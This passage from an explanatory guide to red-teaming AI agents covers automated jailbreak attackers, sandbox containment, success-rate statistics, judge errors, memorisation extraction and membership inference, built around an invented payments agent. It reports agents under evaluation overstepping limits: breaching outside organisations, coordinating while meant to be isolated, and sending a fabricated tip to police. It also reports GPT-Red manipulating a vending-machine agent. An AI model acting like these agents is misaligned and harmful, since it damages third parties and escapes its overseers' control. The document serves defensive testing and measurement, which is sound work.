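Wallace and colleagues encouraged variety by training an attacker against many target models, each robust to different attacks. An attacker trained against a single target often settled on a narrow class of attacks. With many targets, it had to look for each one's particular weakness. They trained an early version against nine models and then tried each successful attack on the other eight. Many didn't transfer, which suggests that the attacker had learned several methods. Nasr and colleagues used a search algorithm that keeps the best attack in each of many categories instead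 of only the best overall. It worked better than a simpler algorithm in a few settings, but they doubt that the choice of algorithm made much difference to how often attacks succeeded.

### People and machines on the same targets

Nasr and colleagues compared the contest participants with their own automated search on 29 scenarios that both had attacked. Each scenario paired a model with a defence, and the models included Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. In every scenario, at least one participant succeeded. The search succeeded in 69 per cent of them, with up to 800 attempts on each.

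The human figure combines the efforts of up to several hundred people per scenario, whereas the search ran only once. Nasr and colleagues think repeated runs would have improved the search's result considerably. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 per cent, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two people did worse than the search. The result supports using a crowd, but it is weak evidence that a typical expert outperforms a machine.

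By July 2026, AI models had gained an advantage over human attackers on at least some tasks. Wallace and colleagues took scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' contest, removed the human-written attacks, and had AI models write new ones against GPT-5.1. OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human contestants when it could write only one attack without seeing the target's response. It did much better when it could test drafts on the target, and GPT-Red did better still. However, OpenAI was evaluating its own system, and people had designed the scenarios and goals. Wallace and colleagues caution that humans may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

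GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office as a small business. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. People chose the three objectives, but GPT-Red worked out how to achieve them without full information about the system.

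Mulla and colleagues report a larger advantage for automation, but their evidence is weaker. On Crucible's 30 challenges, users who automated at least some attempts eventually solved 69.5 per cent of the challenges they tried, while those who worked only by hand solved 47.6 per cent. Users chose their own method, and those able to write an attack program may have been more skilled. The classification also depended partly on persistence, since any session with more than 1,000 requests counted as automated. Dreadnode, which runs Crucible, carried out the study.

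The study is more useful for showing how the methods differ. One automated session extracted a private database table from a chatbot on its 614th attempt, long after most people would have given up. In another challenge, a person working by hand obtained a secret on the twelfth attempt by presenting the request as a game. The median successful solution took 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation, but people probably didn't automate the easy challenges.

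Human and machine ideas can also be combined. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) describes an automated system that succeeded in 75 per cent of cases when it used only attacks devised by people, 78 per cent when it used only attacks it had devised itself, and 82 per cent when it used both, although another passage of the paper gives the last figure as 86 per cent. For the payments company, it would be sensible to have engineers and customers suggest routes to a harm and an attacker model try hundreds of variations on each.

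### Tests that reached real organisations

An automated attacker can make thousands of attempts without supervision, and the target may be an agent that can act on other computers. A mistake in the test environment can harm people who never agreed to take part. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or evaluation, and about half of these reached an outside party. The count comes from TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive at the security company Mitiga, who puts the true number at more than 80.

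In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an evaluation of their ability to break into computer systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them. TechRadar also lists a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, among the affected systems. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach.

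Anthropic's models breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests, Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026. A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 outside systems, including one at a security vendor. According to TechRadar, Anthropic mainly blamed failures in its harness and operations. The models' instructions described an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding with the company that helped run the evaluation had left the test machines connected to the live internet. Such a description has to be true, because a model that thinks it is in a simulation has little reason to hold back when it reaches a real company.

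Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach in May that involved its Gemini model. Meta's disclosures are part of the same count, but TechRadar mostly identifies the affected organisations without saying which developer's agent was responsible. One of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, which the company said went undetected for 72 days. Test environments therefore need monitoring that raises alerts, as well as containment.

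### Containing a test

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to contain a test's effects. It needs several controls because any one of them can fail. Using synthetic data means that a leak exposes nobody. A single-use machine is discarded after one test, so nothing an agent leaves behind can affect the next. An allowlist limits the machine to a few approved network addresses. Under least privilege, the agent gets only the permissions its task requires. Canaries, the fake records described earlier, can be placed outside the permitted area to raise an alarm if an agent reaches them. A named person must have the authority and the means to stop the run.

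The team should test these controls before the first run by trying to break each one. The arrangements in this table are invented.

| Control | Arrangement for the payments agent | Check before the first run |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | Made-up customers and refunds replace the copied records | Search the test database for real customer numbers |
| Single-use machine | A program creates a new machine for each ticket and destroys it afterwards | Leave a file on one machine and confirm that it is missing from the next |
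| Allowlist | The agent can reach only an internal store of software packages, through a gateway that logs every request | Try to open an outside website and the live refund service |
| Least privilege | The deployment token works only on a test copy of the service | Try the token on the live service |
| Canaries | A fake password sits in a folder the agent has no reason to open | Use the password and confirm that an alert arrives |
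| Authority to stop | One engineer on duty can shut down every machine and cancel every credential | Stop a practice run without warning and time it |

Containment has to leave the test realistic enough to be useful. If the agent had no deployment token, the team couldn't find out whether it would release code without approval. A token that works only on a test copy lets the agent make that mistake without affecting customers.

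On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. According to the National Law Review, the agencies recommend least privilege, single-use infrastructure, canaries and strict allowlists with a monitored gateway. They advise developers to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations, and to deny agents access to their logs and monitoring programs.

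According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies want developers to red-team the controls before relying on them. They would allow AI systems to do this only where an action outside the test's scope couldn't harm critical systems. A run should start only if senior leaders have accepted the risk.

The document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed. If an agent escapes the sandbox by following a prompt injection that a red team planted, the event may therefore fall outside the definition. An outside organisation would suffer the same damage in either case, so a red team should apply the same containment to tests with and without planted injections.

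A TechRadar article objects that the recommended monitoring covers the model, harness, machine and network but omits the accounts and access tokens that agents act through. It recommends using the logs of the systems that receive an agent's requests, because the agent can't easily alter those logs. At the payments company, the live refund service should therefore raise an alert if anyone presents a test token, even if the sandbox's logs look normal.

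If an agent escapes, the agencies advise shutting down the affected run, pausing similar agents and cancelling any credentials the agent reached. Before restarting, the developer should rebuild the environment from a verified copy, confirm that the controls work and replay the agent's recorded actions to see whether the new controls would have caught them.

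## Scoring the results and comparing rates

After a test run, a judge applies the success criterion to the replies, logs and changed files from each attempt and decides whether it succeeded. The judge may be a person, a program or another language model. The attack success rate is the share of attempts judged successful. It depends partly on how many attempts the team allowed and how often the judge was wrong, so the same rate can mean quite different things when two teams report it.

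In a hypothetical test, the payments company wants to know whether outsiders' tickets can get its agent to remove permission checks. The team picks 200 checks in the company's code, treats the removal of each as a separate goal, and files one ticket per goal. Trying every proposed change on a test copy of the service would take too long, so a judge model reads the pull requests. It counts 12 successes in 200 goals, or 6 per cent.

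### Attempts and goals

With one ticket per goal, counting attempts gives the same rate as counting goals. Suppose instead that the team files ten tickets for each of 200 goals, and the judge counts 40 successes spread over 25 goals. The rate per attempt is 40 in 2,000, or 2 per cent. The rate per goal, which counts a goal as reached if at least one attempt succeeds, is 25 in 200, or 12.5 per cent. Both rates are correct, but the rate per goal is about six times higher.

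The stopping rule also affects the rate per attempt. If the program moves on after the first success, easy goals use few attempts and hard ones use all ten, so the hard goals lower the average.

Papers often don't make clear which rate they report. *Comparison requires valid measurement* found that papers use the label "Top-1" for two different quantities. Some try a set of attacks on each goal and count the goal as a success if any attack works. Others calculate each attack's success rate across all the goals and report the highest. If one attack works on half the goals and a second works on the other half, the first method gives 100 per cent and the second gives 50. Some papers also test an attack on the goals used to develop it, which tends to raise its success rate, while others use new goals.

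### Repeated attempts

If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. The probability that *K* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ᴷ, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ

This rises quickly with *K*, even when *p* is small:

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 50 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 0.1 per cent | 5 per cent | 32 per cent |
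| 1 per cent | 1 per cent | 39 per cent | 98 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 5 per cent | 92 per cent | nearly 100 per cent |

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to reject a published comparison. In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that their jailbreak method had a success rate of 0.89 on Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 0.31 for GCG, an established method, and concluded that theirs was more effective. Their method left the request unchanged and varied the settings that control how the model chooses its words. For each goal, they collected eight responses from each of 49 combinations of settings, or 392 responses in total. A scoring model then picked the most promising response for the judge to mark. For GCG, they used 500 steps to refine an addition to each request, but then collected only one response.

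The figure of 0.89 therefore estimates how often at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while 0.31 estimates how often a single response does. An attack with a 1 per cent chance per attempt would score about 0.98 on the first measure and 0.01 on the second, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better. A fairer test would also have given GCG 392 attempts, using the different versions it produced during its 500 steps.

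Chouldechova and colleagues then checked how much the settings had contributed to the results. They collected 49 responses to each of 100 requests under every combination of settings. The success rate for a single response stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words). But the chance of at least one success in 49 responses increased steadily with temperature.

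This happened because temperature changed how much the requests varied in difficulty but hardly changed their average difficulty. If 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do, the share that succeed at least once is 20 per cent, whether each is attempted once or 49 times. If every request instead has a 20 per cent chance of success on each attempt, one attempt still gives about 20 per cent, but 49 attempts give nearly 100 per cent. At higher temperatures, more requests had a small chance of success rather than almost none, and repeated attempts turned those small chances into successes.

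A team therefore can't get the right rate per goal by putting its average rate per attempt into the formula. It has to estimate *p* for each goal separately, which normally takes many attempts. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) reduces the number of attempts needed by modelling how the probabilities vary across tasks. With five trials per task, its estimates of success over repeated tries were close to a reference based on 80 trials.

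### Plain repetition as a baseline

The formula is also a reason to compare elaborate attacks with plain repetition. If an attack gets 50 attempts per goal, the team should also test sending the original request 50 times.

Chouldechova and colleagues tested plain repetition on the 160 prompts that Chu and colleagues had published. They used Llama 2 7B Chat, an old model that was among the safest in the original study. With 50 responses per prompt at a high temperature, at least one response succeeded for 83% of the prompts. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original study had scored 88% on this model, and most of the others had scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. Several of the prompts were also harmless questions, which makes success easier, and the result doesn't show how current models behave. But it shows that a high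 rate over 50 attempts isn't evidence of a clever attack unless the attack beats plain repetition.

Which attack looks best can also depend on how many attempts each is allowed. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared two attacks on Vicuna 7B, another small, old model. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64 per cent of goals with up to 25 responses per goal, while DeepInception succeeded on 32 per cent with one. When both had at most five responses, the rewriting attack fell to 16 per cent and DeepInception rose to 66 per cent. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

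They recommend reporting the success rate at several budgets. For the payments company, the relevant budget is the number of tickets an outsider could file before someone noticed.

### Why repeated runs differ

A second run will rarely give the same rate as the first, even if nothing has changed. If each of 200 fresh tickets has a 6 per cent chance of success, runs will average 12 successes, but a single run could easily produce anything from 6 to 18. A team that sees 12 successes before a fix and 8 afterwards can't conclude that the fix worked.

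A model judge adds its own variation because it can give different verdicts on the same response. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested four attacks on five models, using two versions of Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise harmful text, as the judge. They first counted an attack as successful after a single harmful verdict, then required ten in a row. The stricter rule lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations they tried. For one attack, the rate fell from 96 to 80 per cent. When they set the judge's temperature to zero to stop its verdicts varying, the two rules gave the same rates, so the whole difference had come from the judge.

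The ranking of the attacks stayed the same, which helps readers who only want to know which is strongest. Changing the attacks' random seed usually moved the rate by no more than 20 percentage points, but in one case it moved by 50. Some of these results are based on only ten prompts, so changing a single verdict moves the rate by ten points.

Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row is probably too strict as a general rule. If a judge correctly labels a successful attack as harmful 95 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will do so ten times in a row only about 60 per cent of the time. Setting the judge's temperature to zero removes the variation with less computation, although the judge can still make the same error every time.

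### How judge errors change the rate

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it catches. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unsuccessful attempts that it wrongly counts as successes. If *α* is the true success rate, the judge's count has two sources. Real successes make up a share *α* of the attempts, and the judge catches TPR of them. The remaining 1 − *α* are unsuccessful, and it wrongly counts FPR of those. The rate that the team should expect to see is therefore

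expected rate = TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*)

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to two systems that both have a true rate of 0.5. The judge is right 80 per cent of the time on each system, but the average score is 0.46 for the first and 0.60 for the second. These figures imply a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. Anyone comparing the scores would think the first system was safer. Using the same judge for both systems doesn't prevent this mistake, and neither does checking that its overall accuracy is the same on each.

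Andriushchenko and colleagues encountered this problem in 2024. Their judges often marked Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses as harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Their attack had a success rate of 40 per cent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 24 per cent on Claude Haiku when scored by a rule-based judge, but 36 per cent on Sonnet and 64 per cent on Haiku when scored by a ChatGPT judge.

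False positives distort the results more when the team counts a goal as reached after any one success. Suppose a judge has an FPR of 0.03 and the target never fails. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive in 50 attempts at a goal is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78 per cent, so the target would appear to fail on most goals.

### Recent measurements of model judges

Those cases involve older models, but judges were still unreliable in several tests published in 2026. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks against three small models and scored the results in three ways. The simplest method counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success. It gave attacks in languages with little training data a success rate of 96.0 per cent, the highest of any attack. A classifier trained on human preferences gave the same attacks a rate of 62.7 per cent. The third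 method used Qwen3-30B, a general-purpose model, with detailed instructions about what counts as useful help with a harmful request. It gave them a rate of 2.7 per cent, the lowest of any attack.

The researchers read one model's 50 final responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, neither refusing nor helping. The classifier wasn't always more lenient than Qwen3. It gave DeepInception a success rate of zero, while Qwen3 gave it 37.3 per cent. Nobody independently checked Qwen3's verdicts against human labels, so its low figure may not be accurate.

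They also sent 50 unaltered requests, 100 times each, to Llama 2 7B at an ordinary temperature. The three scoring methods found at least one success for 100, 80 and 50 per cent of the requests. One of the researchers read the responses informally and put the figure at about 42 per cent. Repetition did seem to produce some harmful answers after an initial refusal, but fewer than the two cruder methods indicated.

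*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the verdicts of four publicly available judge models with human labels for more than 6,400 responses from four models under several attacks. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges performed only slightly better than chance. One judge was right 45 per cent of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to direct requests and 58 per cent of the time on those from a larger Gemma model. Changing the score at which a response counted as harmful didn't fix the problem.

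The judges don't necessarily get half of all verdicts wrong, because people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged. This left out the many plain refusals, which are easy to mark. But flagged responses determine an attack success rate. One comparison included an attack that generates many responses and keeps the most harmful-looking one. It had the highest reported rate, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false positives. They also found kinds of request on which the judges almost always agreed and were still wrong, so a panel of judges isn't a safe substitute for human labels.

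A judge can also miss most of the real failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a judge checking deployed agents that handle transactions detected only about a fifth of the known fault patterns. In one set of results, the judge flagged nothing. A company can't use such a result to determine whether its agent is safe, because a judge that misses four out of five faults could easily miss all of them.

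These judges had different tasks and different definitions of success, so their scores don't predict how well another judge will do. A team needs to measure its judge's accuracy on a sample of its own results. It should also score the final results with a different judge from the one that guided the attacks, since the attacks may have adapted to the first judge's mistakes.

### Correcting the payments rate

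If the team knows its judge's TPR and FPR, it can solve the earlier equation for the true rate:

*α* = (rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) credits the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. In the invented test of the payments agent, the observed rate was 0.06. If the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.03, the corrected rate is

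(0.06 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) = 0.034

or about 3.4 per cent. So roughly six of the 12 apparent successes are probably false. The correction can't identify which six, but the team can run those 12 changes on the test copy and see whether each really removes a permission check. Running a random sample of the other 188 would give some idea of how many successes the judge missed.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction works only if TPR is greater than FPR. When the two are close, the denominator is small, so a slight error in either number can change the result drastically. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends caution in this case because the correction becomes unstable and the uncertainty can increase sharply.

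The FPR matters most when successes are rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes this point about harmful content online. Most of the payments agent's results are unsuccessful attempts, so even a small share of mistakes among them adds many false successes. The corrected rate is 3.4 per cent with an FPR of 0.03, but it would be 5.6 per cent with an FPR of 0.01 and 1.2 per cent with an FPR of 0.05. Lowering the TPR from 0.90 to 0.80 while keeping the FPR at 0.03 would only raise the corrected rate to 3.9 per cent.

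This makes the correction harder than it looks, because the team has to estimate the FPR from results that people have checked. If the judge wrongly flags three of 100 harmless changes, the true FPR could plausibly be between about 1 and 8.5 per cent. At the upper end, false positives alone could account for all 12 successes. The team needs several hundred checked results before the corrected figure is much more informative than the original.

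The checked results should also resemble those in the test. If the judge finds long pull requests harder to assess and the checked sample contains only short ones, the measured error rates will be wrong for the test. Similarly, a team that reuses error rates from one agent to correct the score of another assumes that the judge makes mistakes equally often on both, which was false in the example with scores of 0.46 and 0.60.

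### Intervals, and what no successes means

A confidence interval gives a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with an observed result. The Wilson interval is a common choice for proportions because it works better than simpler formulas when successes are rare. For an observed proportion *p̂* in *n* independent tests, its ends are

[*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

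where *z* is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. With 12 successes in 200 goals, *p̂* is 0.06 and the interval runs from about 3.5 to 10.2 per cent.

That interval accounts for chance but not for the judge's errors. Applying the correction to both ends gives a range of about 0.5 to 8.3 per cent around the corrected rate of 3.4. The range would be wider if it included the uncertainty in the TPR and FPR. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* provides an interval that includes it, along with a way to decide how many known successes and failures people should label. The results for the payments agent support the conclusion that outsiders' tickets sometimes succeed and that the rate is probably below 10 per cent, but they are too imprecise to distinguish a rate of 3.4 per cent from one of 5.

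A result of no successes also has a confidence interval. By the same reasoning as in Kaur's calculation, 300 independent tests without a success are consistent with a true rate of up to about 1 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. The upper limit is approximately 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of tests.

A 1 per cent limit on the success rate may still leave a substantial risk if an attacker can try repeatedly. An outsider with a 1 per cent chance per ticket who files 50 different tickets has a 39 per cent chance of at least one success. The limit also assumes that the judge catches every success. If the judge catches only a fifth of them, as in *Catching One in Five*, 300 tests without a flagged success are compatible with a true rate of about 5 per cent.

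### The test set and the wider population

So far, we have assumed that the 200 goals represent all the permission checks and tickets that the company might care about. Whether they do depends on how the team chose them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, published as NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often report as one. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on a particular set of questions, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions.

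Benchmark accuracy is a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is its accuracy on the wider population of questions from which the set was drawn. The two estimates may be nearly the same, but the estimate of generalized accuracy is more uncertain because another selection of questions might have been easier or harder. Evaluators often calculate an interval from the spread of the question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, this interval is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy, but the evidence was too weak to show that they differed in generalized accuracy.

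The distinction affects whether a red team should rerun its existing tickets or write new ones. Suppose that 12 of the payments company's tickets always succeed, the other 188 never do, and the judge is perfect. Running the same tickets 50 more times would confirm the rate of 6 per cent on those tickets, but the interval for the wider population would still be 3.5 to 10.2 per cent. To narrow it, the team would have to write more tickets. If the same ticket sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, repeated runs would make both estimates more precise.

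Evaluators can separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question by using a generalised linear mixed model, a statistical method that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. Keller and colleagues tried it on 22 leading models and three benchmarks. A group of models averaged about 83 per cent on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic questions. They tended to answer each table question consistently, but some of those questions were much harder than others. They were less consistent on the logic questions, which varied less in difficulty. The method often gives narrower intervals, but it relies on more assumptions about the data.

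The main difficulty in red teaming is defining the wider population. An attacker model that keeps refining its successful tickets doesn't produce a random sample of what outsiders might write, so its success rate can't be used to estimate the rate in ordinary use. A team that reruns a fixed set of tickets after every update needs only the rate on those tickets, and can use changes in that rate to see whether the agent now handles them better or worse.

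Comparing success rates for different harms is even less reliable. If 6 per cent of attempts to make an agent remove a permission check succeed, and 2 per cent of attempts to make it leak customer records do, the agent may be better at protecting records, or the team may have written weaker tests for leaks. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving someone a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate-level test in another. The two rates become comparable if both sets of tests reflect how often people make such requests in real use.

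### When one failure is enough

Many red teams don't need a rate. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt exercises that serve as an "existence proof", which aim to find examples of bad behaviour and unanticipated problems. If the network log shows that the payments agent sent a planted customer record to an outside address, the company knows the leak is possible and should close the route, whether the agent would do this once in 20 tickets or once in 2,000.

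An event settles the matter only if the company had already decided that it should never happen and the team has verified it from logs or file changes, not from the agent's own account. The team may not have to reproduce the failure, because a leak that shows up in the logs counts even if it is rare.

A rate is useful when the company has to choose between two agents, decide whether a fix has reduced a failure that it can't eliminate, or estimate how many customers a fault will affect. A single failure isn't enough to do any of these. One successful attempt on one agent and no successful attempts on another don't show which is safer, especially if the team made 392 attempts on the first and one on the second.

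## Testing how a model handles data

If a customer's phone number appears in an agent's output, the company has to find out how it got there. The model may have memorised the number during training, or the agent may have read it in a database. Removing the number from the training data would prevent the first leak but not the second. A red team needs separate tests for these two leaks and for two other faults. The examples in this table are invented.

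| Fault | Example | Tests that find it |
|---|---|---|
| The model reproduces memorised training data | A model trained on old tickets completes one with the customer's real phone number | Giving the model the start of a training text; canaries in the training data |
| The system reveals data from a conversation or a search | One customer's request brings up another customer's refund history | Two user accounts; canaries in stored records |
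| The agent uses data for a purpose it was not given for | The agent copies a customer's address from a refund record into a public fault report | The same records, requested for different purposes |
| The agent trusts corrupted data | The agent raises the refund limit because someone altered a policy page | The same task with clean and altered data |

### Completing a training text

To test for memorisation, testers usually give the model the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of a passage from its training data and check whether it produces the next 50 exactly. Developers often report the result when they release a model, according to *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). In the standard version, the model always picks the most likely next token, so it gives the same answer every time and testers make one attempt per passage.

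This version can miss text that the model has memorised. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B, an open model. The correct token was the most likely one for each of the first 36 tokens of the ending. The 37th was only the second most likely, so the model picked a different token and did not return to the original text. When the model chose its tokens partly at random, it had a 16.2 per cent chance of producing the exact ending, so a user could expect to see it after about six tries.

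They therefore define extraction with the same formula that gives the chance of success over repeated attacks. If *q* is the probability that one sample reproduces the ending, a text counts as extractable, for a chosen number of samples *n* and a chosen probability *p*, if

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ ≥ *p*, or equivalently *n* ≥ log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *q*)

Testers who can see the model's probabilities can calculate *q* without generating anything. They run the whole passage through the model once and multiply together the probabilities of each correct token in the ending. If *q* is 0.001, an even chance of seeing the text requires 693 samples (log 0.5 / log 0.999 = 692.8), and a 90 per cent chance requires 2,302. An attacker could collect that many with a program unless the company limits the number of requests, and could often check the results, for example by trying a card number.

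Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues tested 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, a collection of company correspondence in Pythia's training data. With Pythia 2.8B, the standard test extracted 1.3 per cent of the passages, while repeated sampling could extract up to 9.04 per cent. Pythia 1B did worse than GPT-Neo 1.3B on the standard test but better under repeated sampling. To check whether a model could produce such passages by chance, the researchers also tested 10,000 emails from a different collection, which they used as unseen text. Virtually none of these had even a 10 per cent chance of appearing in 50,000 samples.

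Those models are old, but exact matching still misses a lot on newer ones. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, on Wikipedia passages with a threshold of *q* = 0.001. They could extract 1.42 per cent of the passages exactly and 2.57 per cent if they allowed small differences. Some passages with no measurable chance of exact extraction had an over 85 per cent chance of appearing in nearly the same words. Estimating such chances reliably by sampling can take about 100,000 samples per passage, so the researchers instead search for the most likely continuations, which takes about as much computation as 20 samples. For passwords and card numbers, testers should ignore changes in the surrounding words but require every character of the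 secret to match.

Carlini and colleagues extracted training text from a language model in 2021, and Nasr and colleagues did the same with an early version of ChatGPT in 2023. Developers have since added safeguards. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. After a jailbreak, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 produced 76.8 and 70.3 per cent without a jailbreak. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter.

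The settings differed between models, and Ahmed and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank them. Most of their experiments recovered 10 per cent of a book or less, and newer models have since replaced all four that they tested. A bestselling novel probably appears many times in the training data, which makes it easier to extract. The results show that safeguards can fail, but not how likely a model is to reproduce a customer record that appeared once in its training data.

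### Planting canaries in training data

A company that trains a model on its own data can plant canaries in it first. Testers choose a format, such as a fixed sentence followed by a six-digit number, and pick the number at random. After training, they calculate the probability that the model assigns to each of the million possible numbers and rank them from most to least likely. Carlini and colleagues introduced this method in *The Secret Sharer* (2018) and used it on Smart Compose, a Google product that suggests text for emails. The score, called exposure, is

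exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the true canary)

If a six-digit canary ranks fourth, its exposure is log₂ 1,000,000 − log₂ 4 = 19.9 − 2, or about 17.9 bits. A model that had learned nothing about the canary would rank it in the top four only four times in a million. Such a high rank for even one canary is therefore strong evidence of memorisation, provided the testers chose it at random. An attacker who could see the same ranking and check each guess would find the number on the fourth try.

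However, exposure doesn't measure how likely the model is to output the canary. The canary could rank fourth with a probability of only 1 in 100,000 per sample, and a user would then need about 69,000 samples for an even chance of seeing it. The score also depends on the number of candidates. A four-digit canary can't exceed 13.3 bits even if it ranks first, so its score isn't comparable with that of a six-digit one.

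Exposure is most useful for finding weak memorisation. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses it to detect small increases in a canary's probability when the model never outputs the canary. It also compares models trained with and without canaries to see how the planted text affects performance. One high exposure score doesn't show how many real records the model memorised, because those records have different wording and may appear more often. Testers can estimate this better by planting some canaries once and others several times.

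### Membership inference

Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training set. The answer can be sensitive even if nobody can extract the text. If a hospital trained a model only on the notes of patients with one disease, knowing that a person's notes were in the set would reveal the diagnosis.

The simplest way to test whether a model was trained on a text is to check whether the model assigns it an unusually high probability. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains that this method wrongly flags many texts the model was not trained on, because some texts are easy for any model to predict. A stronger method is to train many reference models, some with the text and some without it, and check which group the tested model resembles.

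As with attacks that rarely succeed, the false positive rate matters most when few of the texts were in the training set. In an invented example, a company checks 10,000 customer records, of which 100 were in the training set. A test that finds 60 per cent of those 100 members, with a false positive rate of 10 per cent, flags 60 members and 990 other records, so almost all of its flags are wrong. A test that finds only 20 per cent of the members, but has a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, flags 20 members and about 10 other records. Researchers therefore report the share of members found at a false positive rate of 1 or 0.1 per cent.

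Many published successes at detecting whether a text was in a model's training data came from faulty test sets. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a benchmark in which the training texts were Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and the other texts dated from after January 2023. A classifier that only counted words, with no access to the language model, found 94.7 per cent of the training texts at a false positive rate of 5 per cent, because it was detecting the age of the articles. Wang and colleagues instead compared texts that a model had already processed at some point in its training with texts from the same shuffled set that it hadn't reached yet. On Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, none of six published methods did significantly better than chance overall.

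The stronger method works on language models, but not very well. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 reference models with up to a billion parameters. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a method scores a random member above a random non-member, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Under typical training conditions, AUC stayed below 0.7. For one small model, it rose from 0.62 to 0.74 when they trained twice on half the data instead of once on all of it. This matters for companies that fine-tune a model, since they often train on a small dataset several times.

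Shi, Xiang and colleagues reported similar limits on larger models in *OLMo-Detect* (October 2026). They tried 18 methods on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, and the best averaged an AUC of 0.68. Curated mathematics problems were much easier to detect than other kinds of text. An average AUC doesn't show how many members a method would find at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, so this result isn't enough to decide whether one person's record was in a training set.

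Whether a text counts as part of the training set can be unclear. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a text outside the set may largely repeat one inside it, and that a paraphrase can preserve private details without matching the original. Poor performance by a membership inference attack doesn't rule out extraction. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues found no correlation between the two, so a team concerned about memorisation should test for both.

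### Passwords and keys from public repositories

Coding models train on public code, and programmers often leave credentials in it. One survey cited in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) found 142,479 passwords in 64,045 GitHub repositories. A model that has memorised one of these passwords might output it while completing similar code. A model can also write a new password directly into a program, which is a fault in the generated code but doesn't leak an existing secret.

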